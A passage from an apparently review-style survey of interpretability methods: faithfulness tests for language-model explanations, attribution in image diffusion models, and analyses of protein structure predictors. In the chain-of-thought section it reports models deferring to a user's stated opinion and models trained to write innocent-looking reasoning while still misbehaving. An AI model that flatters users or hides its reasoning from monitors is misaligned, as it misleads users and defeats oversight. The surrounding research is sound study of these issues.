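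Both GPT models almost always chose "Undetermined" and explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, both often chose the man who asked for help, although the situation was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models decline to judge when social identity is involved. A good score can hide the bias an auditor is looking for. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question, yet swapping the men's wealth more than doubled the probability that it would choose the person asking for help.

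Across 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. For one medical question, about a young woman who had collapsed, Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, and never her mental state, which had an effect of 0.32. The method relies on GPT-4o to edit the questions and read the explanations, and it sometimes makes mistakes.

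*Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure to compare reasoning written before the answer with explanations given afterwards. On social-bias questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.42 when it explained itself afterwards and 0.49 to 0.61 with ordinary chains of thought. On medical questions, a small Llama model scored higher when it explained itself afterwards (0.42) than when it reasoned before answering (0.14 to 0.29). Each set had only 20 questions and the intervals overlap widely, so neither kind of self-explanation has proved more faithful in general.

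### Predicting other answers from the explanation

If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. Mayne and colleagues tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They drew 7,000 pairs of similar cases from datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two details. Five other language models saw the first case and the tested model's answer, and predicted its answer to the second case, once without its explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

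NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, NSG is 0.10/0.30, or 33 per cent.

Explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent, which is good evidence that self-explanations reveal something about the model. But most of the benefit did not depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, NSG fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent, and in the other families the substitutes also kept about nine-tenths of the gain. Much of the value evidently comes from a sensible rationale that any capable model could supply. The remaining advantage was small but consistent, which suggests that self-explanations contain some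 information about the model that an outside observer lacks. That information may come from the model's own computation or from facts about its behaviour learned in training.

Some explanations made prediction worse. In about 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight or four women if it swerved. It chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men, although the principle it had clearly stated implied that it would go straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

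Randomness accounts for some of these failures, because a model that answers the same question inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. This inconsistency limited Qwen3-32B's NSG to at most 77.8 per cent, but its actual score was far lower, at 35.6 per cent. The main results come from questions with two possible answers, and researchers have yet to extend the measure convincingly to free text. The results are also averages, so they don't show whether a particular explanation is accurate. A user judging a single explanation would do better to work out how the model should answer a few altered prompts if the explanation is right, and then run them.

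### Training models to explain themselves better

Prediction can also serve as a training signal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models in four steps:

1. Run the model on a question with a cue, such as the user's opinion, and again without it.
2. Show a second model the version with the cue, along with the reasoning and answer, and have it predict the answer without the cue.
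3. If the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and try again up to ten times.
4. Train the model towards reasoning that allows a correct prediction and away from reasoning that does not.

The method also penalises reasoning that attributes the answer to a cue that had no effect. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b this way raised the share of cue-driven answers a reader could detect on a set of logic questions from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Telling a model exactly how the researchers would test it helped much less.

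In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and added that she thought the answer was no. Before training, the model answered "no" without giving her opinion as a reason. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate, wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answered "no". Training made the deference visible but did not remove it. This training differs from rewarding a model for reasoning that looks harmless. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained that way learned to write innocent-looking reasoning but kept misbehaving.

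The improvement carried over well to cues that the model had not seen in training. Hase and Potts had less success when they trained models separately on more varied questions written by a language model. Prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and in some datasets that was because the answers had become more predictable, not because the explanations had improved. For the cues, Hase and Potts calculated a score as the geometric mean of the detection rate and the rate of correctly clearing uninfluenced answers. After training, it rose from 34 to 72 per cent for cues in favour of an option but only from 53 to 57 per cent for cues against one. A model trained to report that it followed a user's opinion may therefore still leave out a warning that steered it away from the right answer.

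## Explaining a generated image

A generated image has no score to explain, so the investigator must first choose a measurable property of the image as the target. This could be the presence of a dog, the dog's position relative to a cat, or how well the whole image matches the prompt.

Different features of a generated image, such as an object's position and its shape, can have different explanations. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small models to draw two shapes from prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". They blocked individual cross-attention heads, which carry information from the words of the prompt to patches of the image. Blocking one head cut the share of images with the right arrangement from 67 to 33 per cent, while blocking another cut the share with the right shapes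 from 90 to 76 per cent.

For a property that an image either has or lacks, the natural quantity to explain is the share of images that have it across many random starts. To explain a single image, the investigator keeps its random start fixed, changes something else and checks whether the property remains.

### Maps from words to pixels

The most familiar explanation of a generated image is a heat map for each word of the prompt. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, introduced the standard method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), on Stable Diffusion, an open model. At each denoising step, every patch of the unfinished image divides its attention among the words. DAAM enlarges these grids of attention weights to the size of the picture and adds them up. For word *k*, the map is:

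*D*ₖ(*x*, *y*) = Σ *F*ₖ(*x*, *y*), summed over all heads, layers and steps

To outline a region, the user keeps the points where *D*ₖ is at least some fraction of its highest value. A fraction of 0.4 worked best.

Tang and colleagues compared these regions with object outlines they had drawn by hand. The overlap (the shared area divided by the total area the two cover) averaged 64.8 per cent for common objects, compared with 20.4 per cent for a baseline that marked the whole picture. Fifty raters also judged the maps, rating those for nouns, verbs and adjectives about "good" and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

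In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) averaged the maps from only the 30 heads, out of 128, most relevant to animals. This raised the overlap on animal pictures from 0.754 to 0.777. Choosing heads can also show why a picture went wrong. Given "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. The animal heads highlighted only the rodent, and the electronics heads highlighted only the device.

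Neither overlap nor ratings measure faithfulness. Ratings measure plausibility, and overlap can penalise a map for correctly showing a mistake. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) describes an image containing a carrot and an eggplant. When the prompt includes "a purple carrot", the attention for "carrot" moves to the eggplant. That map overlaps poorly with the carrot, but it may accurately show how the model matched the words to the image.

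The maps can also mislead when an object is missing. In an example from *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), a prompt for a cat and a frog produced no frog, and the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant regions. DAAM's cut-off makes this hard to notice because it is a fraction of each map's own maximum, so every word gets a highlighted region whether or not it had any effect.

Leaving a word out is a better test of its effect. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, measured how much the network's noise prediction changes when it sees the prompt without the word:

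*i*ⱼ = ½ ∫ E[(ε̂(*x*_α | *c*) − ε̂(*x*_α | *c*, *w*))ⱼ²] dα

Here *w* is the word, *c* is the rest of the prompt, *x*_α is the picture with noise added at level α, ε̂ is the predicted noise and *j* is a position in the image. In a hospital scene, attention highlighted the bed, but deleting "bed" from the prompt hardly changed the picture, and the new measure was correctly low. Across 100 images, the new measure predicted the size of such changes much better than attention did. Attention was slightly better at outlining objects, with an overlap of 34.9 per cent against 33.2 for the new measure, so a benchmark based on outlines would have ranked attention higher even though it was worse at predicting effects. Neither could predict where the picture would change when one word altered the whole scene.

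Word maps also cannot explain details that the prompt never mentions, such as the colour of the flowers in "a photo of flowers". In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) generated many pictures from vague prompts, labelled them with a classifier and trained probes to predict the labels from each layer. The probes worked best after self-attention layers, where patches of the image draw on one another rather than on the prompt. To test this result, the team altered activations in two to four of those layers, and their measure of gender imbalance fell from 0.564 to 0.087. For a single prompt and an even target, that would mean going from about 90 per cent of one gender to about 56 per cent.

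### Heads, blocks and learned features

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) traced which layers of Stable Diffusion cause objects and styles to appear in an image. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reported that this tracing did not generalise to other models. It proposed giving a few cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest and checking how the image changes. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) applied a similar idea to newer models, including FLUX. If giving a few blocks a neutral prompt makes a concept disappear from the image, those blocks were needed to draw it.

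Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer finer parts of a model to intervene on. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, found SAE features in FLUX.1 more interpretable than its neurons and used them to steer the images it generated. But an ordinary SAE describes only one of the many steps in which an image forms. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, trained an SAE on the whole sequence. They first removed whatever a linear formula could predict from the previous step, so that the features would represent what was new at each step.

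Yeung and colleagues tested the method by switching the prompt partway through 1,160 runs of Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example from a cat to a tiger. Each switch came at one of four steps. The five features that changed most identified the right step in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. A sparse autoencoder trained without the subtraction did no better than chance. This is good evidence that the features track when the prompt changed, but Yeung and colleagues leave open what the features mean and whether they cause anything.

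### DifFRACT: a circuit for the colour red

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapts attribution graphs from language models to FLUX.1[schnell], an open model that generates an image in four steps. The model processes text and image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. The researchers trained transcoders to imitate the MLPs in both streams, and gave them the step number because activations change so much between steps. At three depths in each stream, the transcoders matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of SAEs with the same number of active features.

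The graphs show that the prompt's influence fades during generation. Text accounted for 89.9 per cent of the attribution at the first step and 5.4 per cent at the last. Interventions also showed this. Suppressing the features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of pictures, but suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it.

One graph concerns the prompt "a white stop sign", for which the model tends to draw a red sign. A feature in the image stream is active on red regions. In the graph, features on the words "stop sign" increase this feature's activation more than features for "white" reduce it. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature together with three of the text features that contribute to it. On this and two similar prompts, 26 to 30 of every 30 pictures then had the requested colour. Suppressing the red feature alone corrected only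 a minority of the pictures.

Changing four features might work better than changing one, no matter which features they are. To check this, the team compared several ways of choosing the other three, on eight prompts with 30 random starts each. An annotator labelled the pictures without knowing which method had produced them.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour (%) | Object destroyed (%) |
|---|---|---|
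| None | 36.2 | 0.8 |
| Red feature alone | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 0.4 |
| Plus three chosen by contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 75.8 |
| Plus the three most often active alongside it | 76.7 | 21.7 |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1 | 13.8 |

Features chosen using the graph changed the colour more successfully than features that are often active together, but the difference is not statistically significant. They did destroy fewer objects. Three of the eight prompts also came from the earlier test. The interventions multiplied each activation by −80, which puts the network far outside its normal range. They show that these features can control the colour, but they are weaker evidence that the features determined it in the original run.

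The graph also explains only one feature at one step, and it leaves out the 38 blocks that process text and image together. For image features, labelled parts account for 46 per cent of the value to be explained and error terms for 30 per cent. Mazur and colleagues built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, so the published cases are a favourable selection, as they are for language models.

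### Which training images mattered

A training image influenced a generated picture if a model trained without that image would be less able to make the picture. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this idea for diffusion models and gives a way to check attributions by counterfactuals. Researchers can't retrain the model for every possible set of removed images, so they need a shortcut.

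Attribution by unlearning reverses the question. It adjusts the model to forget the generated picture, then looks for training images that the model has also partly forgotten. The score of a training image *z* is:

τ(*z*) = *L*(*z*, θ′) − *L*(*z*, θ)

*L* is the denoising error, θ denotes the original weights and θ′ denotes the weights after unlearning. The method has to test every training image, so with about 100,000 of them it takes more than two hours for each generated image.

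Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, trained a small network to imitate a slower attribution method's rankings of training images. They ran the slower method on about 5,000 generated pictures, and the network learned to give each picture an embedding close to those of its most influential training images. Attributing a new picture then requires a similarity search, which takes about 19 milliseconds.

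To check the results, the team removed the 500 highest-ranked training images for each of 110 pictures, retraining the model from scratch each time and measuring its error on that picture. The error rose by an average of 0.00351 after removing 500 random images, 0.00528 with the fast method and 0.00583 with the slow one. The fast method therefore had about three-quarters of the slow method's advantage over random removal. Ordinary similarity search, using the same features before training, had about three-fifths of that advantage, so visual similarity alone is a weaker guide. The comparison with random removal is needed because retraining changes the picture anyway. Pictures that the retrained models made from the same noise had an average CLIP similarity to the originals of 0.79 after random removal and 0.74 after removal of the fast method's top 500.

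Retraining Stable Diffusion so many times would take too much computation, so for that model Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues checked only whether the fast method reproduced the slow method's ranking of 100,000 candidates from some 400 million training images. This test would not detect any errors in the slow method. The fast method also predicts only the order of the images, so the top-ranked one may have influenced the output a great deal or hardly at all.

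### Scores borrowed from other work

Researchers often evaluate interventions on image models with scores that were designed for other purposes and don't measure whether an explanation is true. CLIP similarity measures how well a picture matches a text. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of two sets of images, and LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) estimates how different two pictures look to a person.

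*DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) provides an open toolkit for intervening on different parts and steps of image models, and reports all three scores. In one demonstration, the researchers trained an intervention to add spectacles to pictures from SDXL-Turbo. For the prompt "A photo of Jack Sparrow", it worked best in the network's final blocks, but that version had the lowest CLIP score, 0.246 against 0.321 with no intervention. The prompt doesn't mention spectacles, so adding them need not improve the picture's match to it. The same version had the highest FID and LPIPS, which shows only that the picture had changed a lot. Two different prompts elsewhere in the results have identical FID and LPIPS values, presumably because the software calculated them over a whole batch, so these values can't show how either picture changed.

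CLIP similarity is especially poor for questions about position. Kong and colleagues gave OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, pictures that each had two captions, one correct and one with the two objects swapped. For captions with "to the left of", it chose the correct one 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. To explain an object's position, an investigator should use an object detector or ask people who do not know which pictures come from the intervention.

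### What carries over to DALL·E

Outsiders never had DALL·E's weights or training data, so they could not apply the internal methods to it or trace its pictures to training images. While the service was running, they could reword a prompt, generate many pictures and count how often the target appeared. Now they have only saved prompts and pictures. These can suggest an explanation, for example if every saved picture of a stop sign is red, but nobody outside OpenAI can test it by experiment.

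Running an old DALL·E prompt on Stable Diffusion or FLUX produces an explanation that may not apply to DALL·E, because different models can produce matching pictures through different mechanisms. Wang, Fan and Pan found that their models used two separate heads for position and shape with one text encoder, but read both from a single token with another. In *DifFRACT*, the text's share of influence fell almost to zero by the last step in two versions of FLUX but was still about a third in Stable Diffusion 3.5. DALL·E 2 also first turns the caption into an image embedding, and a map of attention to words would not show any effect a word has through that embedding.

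### A procedure for one prompt

Suppose an open model draws a red sign for "a white stop sign". An investigator could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the target.** Define it as "the face of the sign is mostly red" and have two people label some pictures independently. If they often disagree, the target is too vague.
2. **Fix the noise.** Generate 30 pictures from recorded random seeds, then repeat a few. If the same seed gives a different picture, later comparisons will be unreliable.
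3. **Change the words.** Using the same seeds, try "a stop sign", "a white sign" and "a white road sign". If the whole scene changes, the test has not isolated the colour.
4. **Map the words.** Compare the maps for "white" and "stop sign" at several steps. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) reports that when a model fails to draw an object, its map often scatters over unrelated regions or shifts between steps. A neat map is also suspect if removing the word in step 3 had no effect.
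5. **Intervene.** Suppress the heads or features that seem responsible, and separately suppress the same number of others. The explanation fails if the comparison works just as well, and the test is inconclusive if the sign itself disappears.
6. **Try new cases.** Repeat the intervention with fresh seeds and with another object that is usually red. If it works only on the original pictures, the explanation may fit those pictures by accident. If it works on new stop signs but not on a blue strawberry, it may be correct but narrow. The graph-based intervention in *DifFRACT* destroyed the strawberry in all 30 pictures.

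## Explaining a predicted protein structure

AlphaFold gives every predicted structure confidence scores, which estimate the prediction's accuracy and are easy to mistake for an explanation of it. One of them, pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test), rates each residue (amino acid) from 0 to 100 by estimating how well the distances around it would match those in an experimental structure. A score above 70 generally means that the backbone is right, and a score above 90 that the structure is very likely to agree closely with experiment, as Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) explain in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*. Another score, the predicted aligned error, estimates for each pair of residues how far out of place one would be if the predicted and true structures were aligned on the other. A protein with two rigid parts joined by a loose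 link can have a high pLDDT in both parts and a high predicted aligned error between them. The shape of each part is then probably right, but their arrangement may not be.

Both scores estimate how wrong the structure may be, but they don't identify the residues, related sequences or internal steps that produced it. The scores also come from the same network as the structure, so both can be wrong at once. In *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, Mehta (2026) added random noise to most of AlphaFold 2's weights but left the part that computes pLDDT intact. Some of the resulting structures had a pLDDT of 91 even though the chain had broken into pieces.

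An explanation needs a more specific target than the whole structure. A good question to investigate is why a particular stretch of the protein's chain is predicted to form a beta hairpin rather than an alpha helix, because standard software can recognise both shapes in a predicted structure. In an alpha helix, the chain coils like a spring. In a beta hairpin, two extended strands run side by side in opposite directions, joined by a short loop.

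### Which residues mattered

The simplest approach is to delete or substitute residues, run the model again and compare the structures. *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction* (Hayes and Krishnan, 2025) mentions two such studies. One from 2023 searched for sets of deletions or substitutions that would change AlphaFold's prediction, and one from 2025 used SHAP to estimate how much each amino acid contributed.

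These methods have a problem specific to proteins, because AlphaFold also uses an alignment of related sequences. Masters and colleagues point out that after a few substitutions, the database search will very likely return the same relatives. If changing a residue has no effect, the residue may not have mattered, or the relatives may have supplied the missing information. An investigator can distinguish these cases by also changing the corresponding column of the alignment.

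No amino acid is a neutral baseline. Glycine is a common substitute because it has almost no side chain, but it also makes the protein's backbone more flexible. An attribution that uses glycine as the baseline therefore combines the effects of losing the original side chain and loosening the backbone.

### Which components mattered

Hayes and Krishnan measured how AlphaFold 2 performs when parts of the network are missing. They ran its published weights in OpenFold, an open-source reimplementation, and skipped one type of operation in all 48 Evoformer blocks. They compared predictions for 154 proteins with the experimental structures using the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and generally exceeds 0.5 when two structures have the same fold.

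The transitions, small networks that process each entry of a table separately, were essential. Skipping the sequence table's transitions lowered the median TM-score by 0.829, and skipping the pairwise table's transitions lowered it by 0.765, which is close to total failure. Column attention was the most important type of attention. When it was the only type left, the median score fell by just 0.089. In AlphaFold 2's original design, column attention lets related sequences exchange information about the same position, although Hayes and Krishnan describe row and column attention the other way round. They conclude that the network relies heavily on evolutionary relationships.

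Two of the operations on triangles of residues appear to be partly redundant. Skipping triangle attention hardly affected the predictions for most proteins, and the effect of skipping the triangle multiplicative update varied widely between proteins, but skipping both led to poor accuracy. Anyone who tested only triangle attention might have wrongly concluded that the network did not need operations on triangles.

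A large drop shows that the trained network cannot work without a component, but not what the component contributed to a particular structure. Removing an operation from every block also gives the remaining operations inputs unlike any they received in training. The averages hide differences between proteins. Removing column attention tended to damage predictions more for longer proteins, with a rank correlation of 0.40. To explain one prediction, an investigator would have to repeat the test on that protein.

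### Which concepts the network represents

*PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder adapted to pairs of residues to look for recognisable biological concepts inside Boltz-2, an open model similar to AlphaFold 3. An ordinary sparse autoencoder would be unwieldy, because a protein with 300 residues has 90,000 entries in its pairwise table. PairSAE first compresses the table into a summary for each residue, then uses one set of features to reconstruct both tables.

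The team compared the features with annotations in UniProt, a public protein database. For each concept, they chose the feature that predicted it best on one set of proteins and tested that feature on another. They scored the match with F1, which combines precision (the share of marked residues that have the annotation) with recall (the share of annotated residues that the feature marks). One feature matched the active sites of proteases, a class of enzymes, with an F1 of 0.93. Another matched disulfide bonds, which link distant parts of a chain, with an F1 of 0.79.

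Overall, 29.1 per cent of concepts had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5, compared with 0.8 per cent for the comparison method. When recall was calculated over whole complexes instead of single residues, the figures were 53.2 and 19.7 per cent. The threshold is fairly low, since a feature that marks every annotated residue and twice as many others has an F1 of 0.5. The comparison method used individual neurons from the last layer of ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, so the two methods differ in the underlying model as well as in how they decompose it. PairSAE also provided 16,384 features to match with concepts, while that layer of ESM-2 has 1,280 neurons. The result therefore shows that Boltz-2's activations contain many biological concepts, but not how much the autoencoder helped to reveal them.

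PairSAE's design also limits what it can represent about pairs. It reconstructs each entry of the pairwise table as

*ẑ*ᵢⱼ = *D*_row *h*ᵢ + *D*_col *h*ⱼ + *b*

where *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the features of the two residues. This is a sum of something about residue *i* and something about residue *j*. Suppose residue 1 touches residue 2 and residue 3 touches residue 4, but 1 does not touch 4 and 3 does not touch 2. If the table records a contact as 1 and no contact as 0, the entries for the two contacts add up to 2 and the entries for the two non-contacts add up to 0. Under the formula, both totals must be the same, because they contain the same four residue terms. PairSAE therefore cannot fully reproduce even this simple pattern of contacts, and contacts are a large part of what a folded structure is.

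Claims about what a network represents also depend on how researchers divide their data. In *When Does Structure Help?*, Chauhan (2026) trained linear probes on representations from ESM-2 and AlphaFold 2 to predict how much each residue moves in simulations. When the training and test data could share proteins, the predictions from ESM-2 had a correlation of 0.672 with the simulations, and those from AlphaFold 2's pairwise representation had about 0.600. When Chauhan kept each protein entirely in one set or the other, the correlations fell to 0.407 and 0.436, which reversed the ranking. Flexible proteins have many flexible residues, so a probe can score well by recognising a protein from the training data.

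As with any probe, even a perfect match with a biological label would not show that the model uses the concept. Interventions could test whether it does, but Migliorini and colleagues leave them to future work.

### Which concepts cause the structure

In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) intervened on three open models: OpenFold; ESMFold, which uses ESM-2 instead of an alignment; and Boltz-1, the predecessor of Boltz-2. Each has a sequence representation and a pairwise representation.

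The main method was activation patching. The researchers ran a donor protein containing a hairpin and a target protein containing a helix through the model, copied the donor's activations into 15 to 20 residues of the target, and checked whether the model now predicted a hairpin there. They also did the reverse, for a total of about 10,000 experiments on 200 target proteins. Copying both representations in all 48 blocks produced the donor's shape in about 40 per cent of cases.

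To find out when each representation matters, they then took the cases where full patching had worked and copied only one representation at a single block. The table gives the success rate in per cent at the best block in each range.

| Model | Sequence, blocks 0–11 | Sequence, blocks 36–47 | Pairwise, blocks 0–11 | Pairwise, blocks 36–47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | 40.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 25.0 |
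| OpenFold | 40.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 34.2 |
| Boltz-1 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 35.4 |

In ESMFold and OpenFold, the sequence representation determines the shape early and the pairwise representation determines it later. Boltz-1 fits this pattern less well, because its pairwise patches worked from block 3 to block 47, nearly the whole network. Lu and colleagues suggest this is partly because Boltz-1 passes information from the sequence representation to the pairwise one only in its first four blocks, so later blocks do not overwrite a pairwise patch.

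They also traced how the information moves between the two representations. After patching the sequence representation at block 0, they measured how far the pairwise representation *z* had shifted from the target towards the donor:

α = ⟨*z*_patched − *z*_target, *z*_donor − *z*_target⟩ / ‖*z*_donor − *z*_target‖²

An α of 0 matches the target along this line, and 1 matches the donor. In ESMFold, α rose quickly over about the first ten blocks. Blocking the pathway from sequence to pairs during those blocks prevented the rise and nearly eliminated the hairpins. This result is much stronger evidence than the patching rates alone because it identifies the route through which the patch acted.

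#### Early blocks and chemistry

Lu and colleagues suspected that the early blocks pass on information about electric charge, because opposite charges on facing strands help hold a hairpin together. They found a charge direction by subtracting the average activation of negatively charged residues from that of positively charged ones. They then added this direction to one helix of a target protein and subtracted it from the neighbouring helix, leaving the amino acid sequence unchanged. Doing this in early blocks turned helices into hairpins in up to 20 per cent of cases in ESMFold and OpenFold and 8 per cent in Boltz-1.

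A large enough push in any direction might disrupt a helix, but control pushes of the same size in random directions, applied to the same residues and blocks, had a median effect of at most 0.2 per cent. The sign of the change also mattered. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms (a billionth of a metre) further apart, while giving two helices opposite charges drew them together. On small proteins, stronger steering moved the strands further until the effect levelled off.

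The team repeated the test for hydrophobicity, the tendency to avoid water, using only uncharged residues to find the direction. In helices with one water-avoiding face, they steered that face towards the water-friendly direction and the opposite face the other way. The share of the originally water-avoiding face exposed to water rose from 23 per cent to 66 in ESMFold, 62 in OpenFold and 47 in Boltz-1. Charge and hydrophobicity therefore have different effects on the structure, each roughly what a chemist would expect. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the directions may still include other properties that the chosen residues share.

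#### Late blocks and geometry

In late blocks, a linear probe could predict the distance between two residues from their pairwise entry with an *R*² of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Moving the entries toward shorter distances produced hairpins in 16 to 18 per cent of cases. Moving them the other way pushed the targeted residues 10.86 ångströms apart on average, compared with 0.20 for moves of the same size in a random direction.

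Hairpins are small and local, so the team also tested contacts between distant parts of the chain, separated by a median of 132 residues. Patching the pairwise representation created the intended contact in 46 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Random changes of the same size did so in 6 to 9 per cent, partly by shrinking the whole protein. Patches from donors without the contact never created it. Patches from donors with the contact therefore transferred a specific arrangement instead of just pulling the protein together.

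Patching can help explain a mistake. For example, ESMFold predicted the experimental fold of a protein with the database code 1d20, but OpenFold and Boltz-1 both predicted the same wrong fold. OpenFold's agreement with the experimental distances was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Copying ESMFold's pairwise state into OpenFold at block 24 or earlier raised the agreement to 0.55 at most, but copying it at block 28 raised the agreement to 0.98. OpenFold's middle blocks evidently produced the wrong fold even when they received the right one. Copying Boltz-1's state, which encoded the same wrong fold, made no difference at any block.

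These experiments are the best causal evidence so far about how such models reach a structure, but they have limits. Full patching failed in about 60 per cent of cases, and many of the structures it produced had physical defects. In OpenFold, a third had broken chains and half had atoms too close together. Lu and colleagues also switched off recycling, which normally sends the result back through the network several times, so their findings describe a single pass. The experiments show that charge can change a prediction, but they do not establish that it decided any particular one.

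### Weakening AlphaFold 2's weights

Mehta's study, published in July 2026, asks which parts of a structure survive as the network gets weaker. The method multiplies the weights in the first *d* Evoformer blocks by a factor such as 0.75 and blurs each weight slightly with its neighbours:

*W*′ = λ · *G*_σ(*W*)

Here λ is the scaling factor and *G*_σ is the blurring. At the main setting, scaling accounts for more than 99 per cent of the change.

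Mehta applied this to ubiquitin, a small protein whose folding is well understood, and sorted its contacts into three groups. With 84 of 192 settings, the weakening made every group lose more than half its contacts. The group around a loop and a short helix always broke up first. The folding nucleus, the most stable part in experiments, lasted longest in 67 of the 84 and tied for longest in the other 17. Random noise of the same total size broke the chain in 80 per cent of runs, compared with 18 per cent for the scaling and blurring.

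The noise comparison shows that not all damage produces this order, but scaling is a far gentler change than noise. It shrinks the weights while preserving their proportions, so the network still does roughly the same calculations at lower strength. Any gradual weakening might break the least supported contacts first, and Mehta accepts that a smooth failure of the network could still explain the result. The experiments also used a much smaller alignment than the default, because a fuller one suppressed the effect. The order of contact loss was observed in only one protein.

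The method may be more useful for finding what the network lacks. KaiB, a protein from the circadian clock of certain bacteria, switches between two folds, but AlphaFold 2 predicts only one of them. Weakening the network made that fold unravel but never produced the other fold with any of AlphaFold 2's five published sets of weights. For alpha-synuclein, which has no fixed shape, the five sets gave five different results, so an explanation of one set's prediction may not apply to the others.

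### Testing predictions against physics

Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule bound to it. Masters and colleagues tested whether four of these models respond sensibly when the binding site changes. One test used CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged residues help hold it in place. The researchers replaced all 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP, in three ways. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound.

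| Binding site | Simulated probability of binding | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | ATP in the right place |
| All 11 changed to glycine | 0.42 | ATP in the same place |
| All 11 changed to phenylalanine, which is bulky | 0.00 | ATP at or near the old site, and fully inside it in two models |
| Each changed to a very different residue | 0.00 | ATP still in the old site |

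The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, since ATP also stayed bound 42 per cent of the time in the simulations. The other two results are much harder to defend. Several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The team also made the same three kinds of change to 285 protein complexes, and AlphaFold 3 kept the molecule in its original position in more than half of the cases it had first predicted correctly. Even among complexes with a confidence score above 80, between 42 and 52 per cent still had the molecule in its original position after the change, compared with 78 per cent with no change.

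One possible defense of the models is that they must place the molecule somewhere, because they cannot output that it does not bind. A placement in the old site might then mean only that the molecule would most likely go there if it bound at all. This could explain some of the placements, but not the overlapping atoms.

Simulations can also correct an expert's intuition. In another test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups one at a time to glucose, which should gradually stop it from binding to an enzyme. Their simulations gave a probability of 0.81 that glucose would stay bound with one methyl group, and 0.06 with two. Yet when Chai-1, one of the four models, moved the glucose out after the first methyl group, they described this as the expected response.

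Masters and colleagues suggest that the models keep placing ATP in the old site because the alignment and similar known structures hardly change when the binding site does. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that the accuracy of such models correlates strongly with similarity to their training data, which would also fit a reliance on past examples. Neither result identifies the cause of any particular prediction. An investigator could test the suggestion by rerunning the prediction for the altered protein with the alignment removed or edited to match. If the model then places ATP elsewhere, the alignment was probably causing the earlier placement.

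These results and the finding that charge steers the structure can both be true. Lu and colleagues made a large change to an internal charge signal and measured changes in the protein's own fold. Masters and colleagues changed the residues but left the model its other evidence about where ATP binds. Boltz-1, which both teams tested, may respond to charge but give it too little weight when the alignment conflicts with it.

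### What chemistry can check

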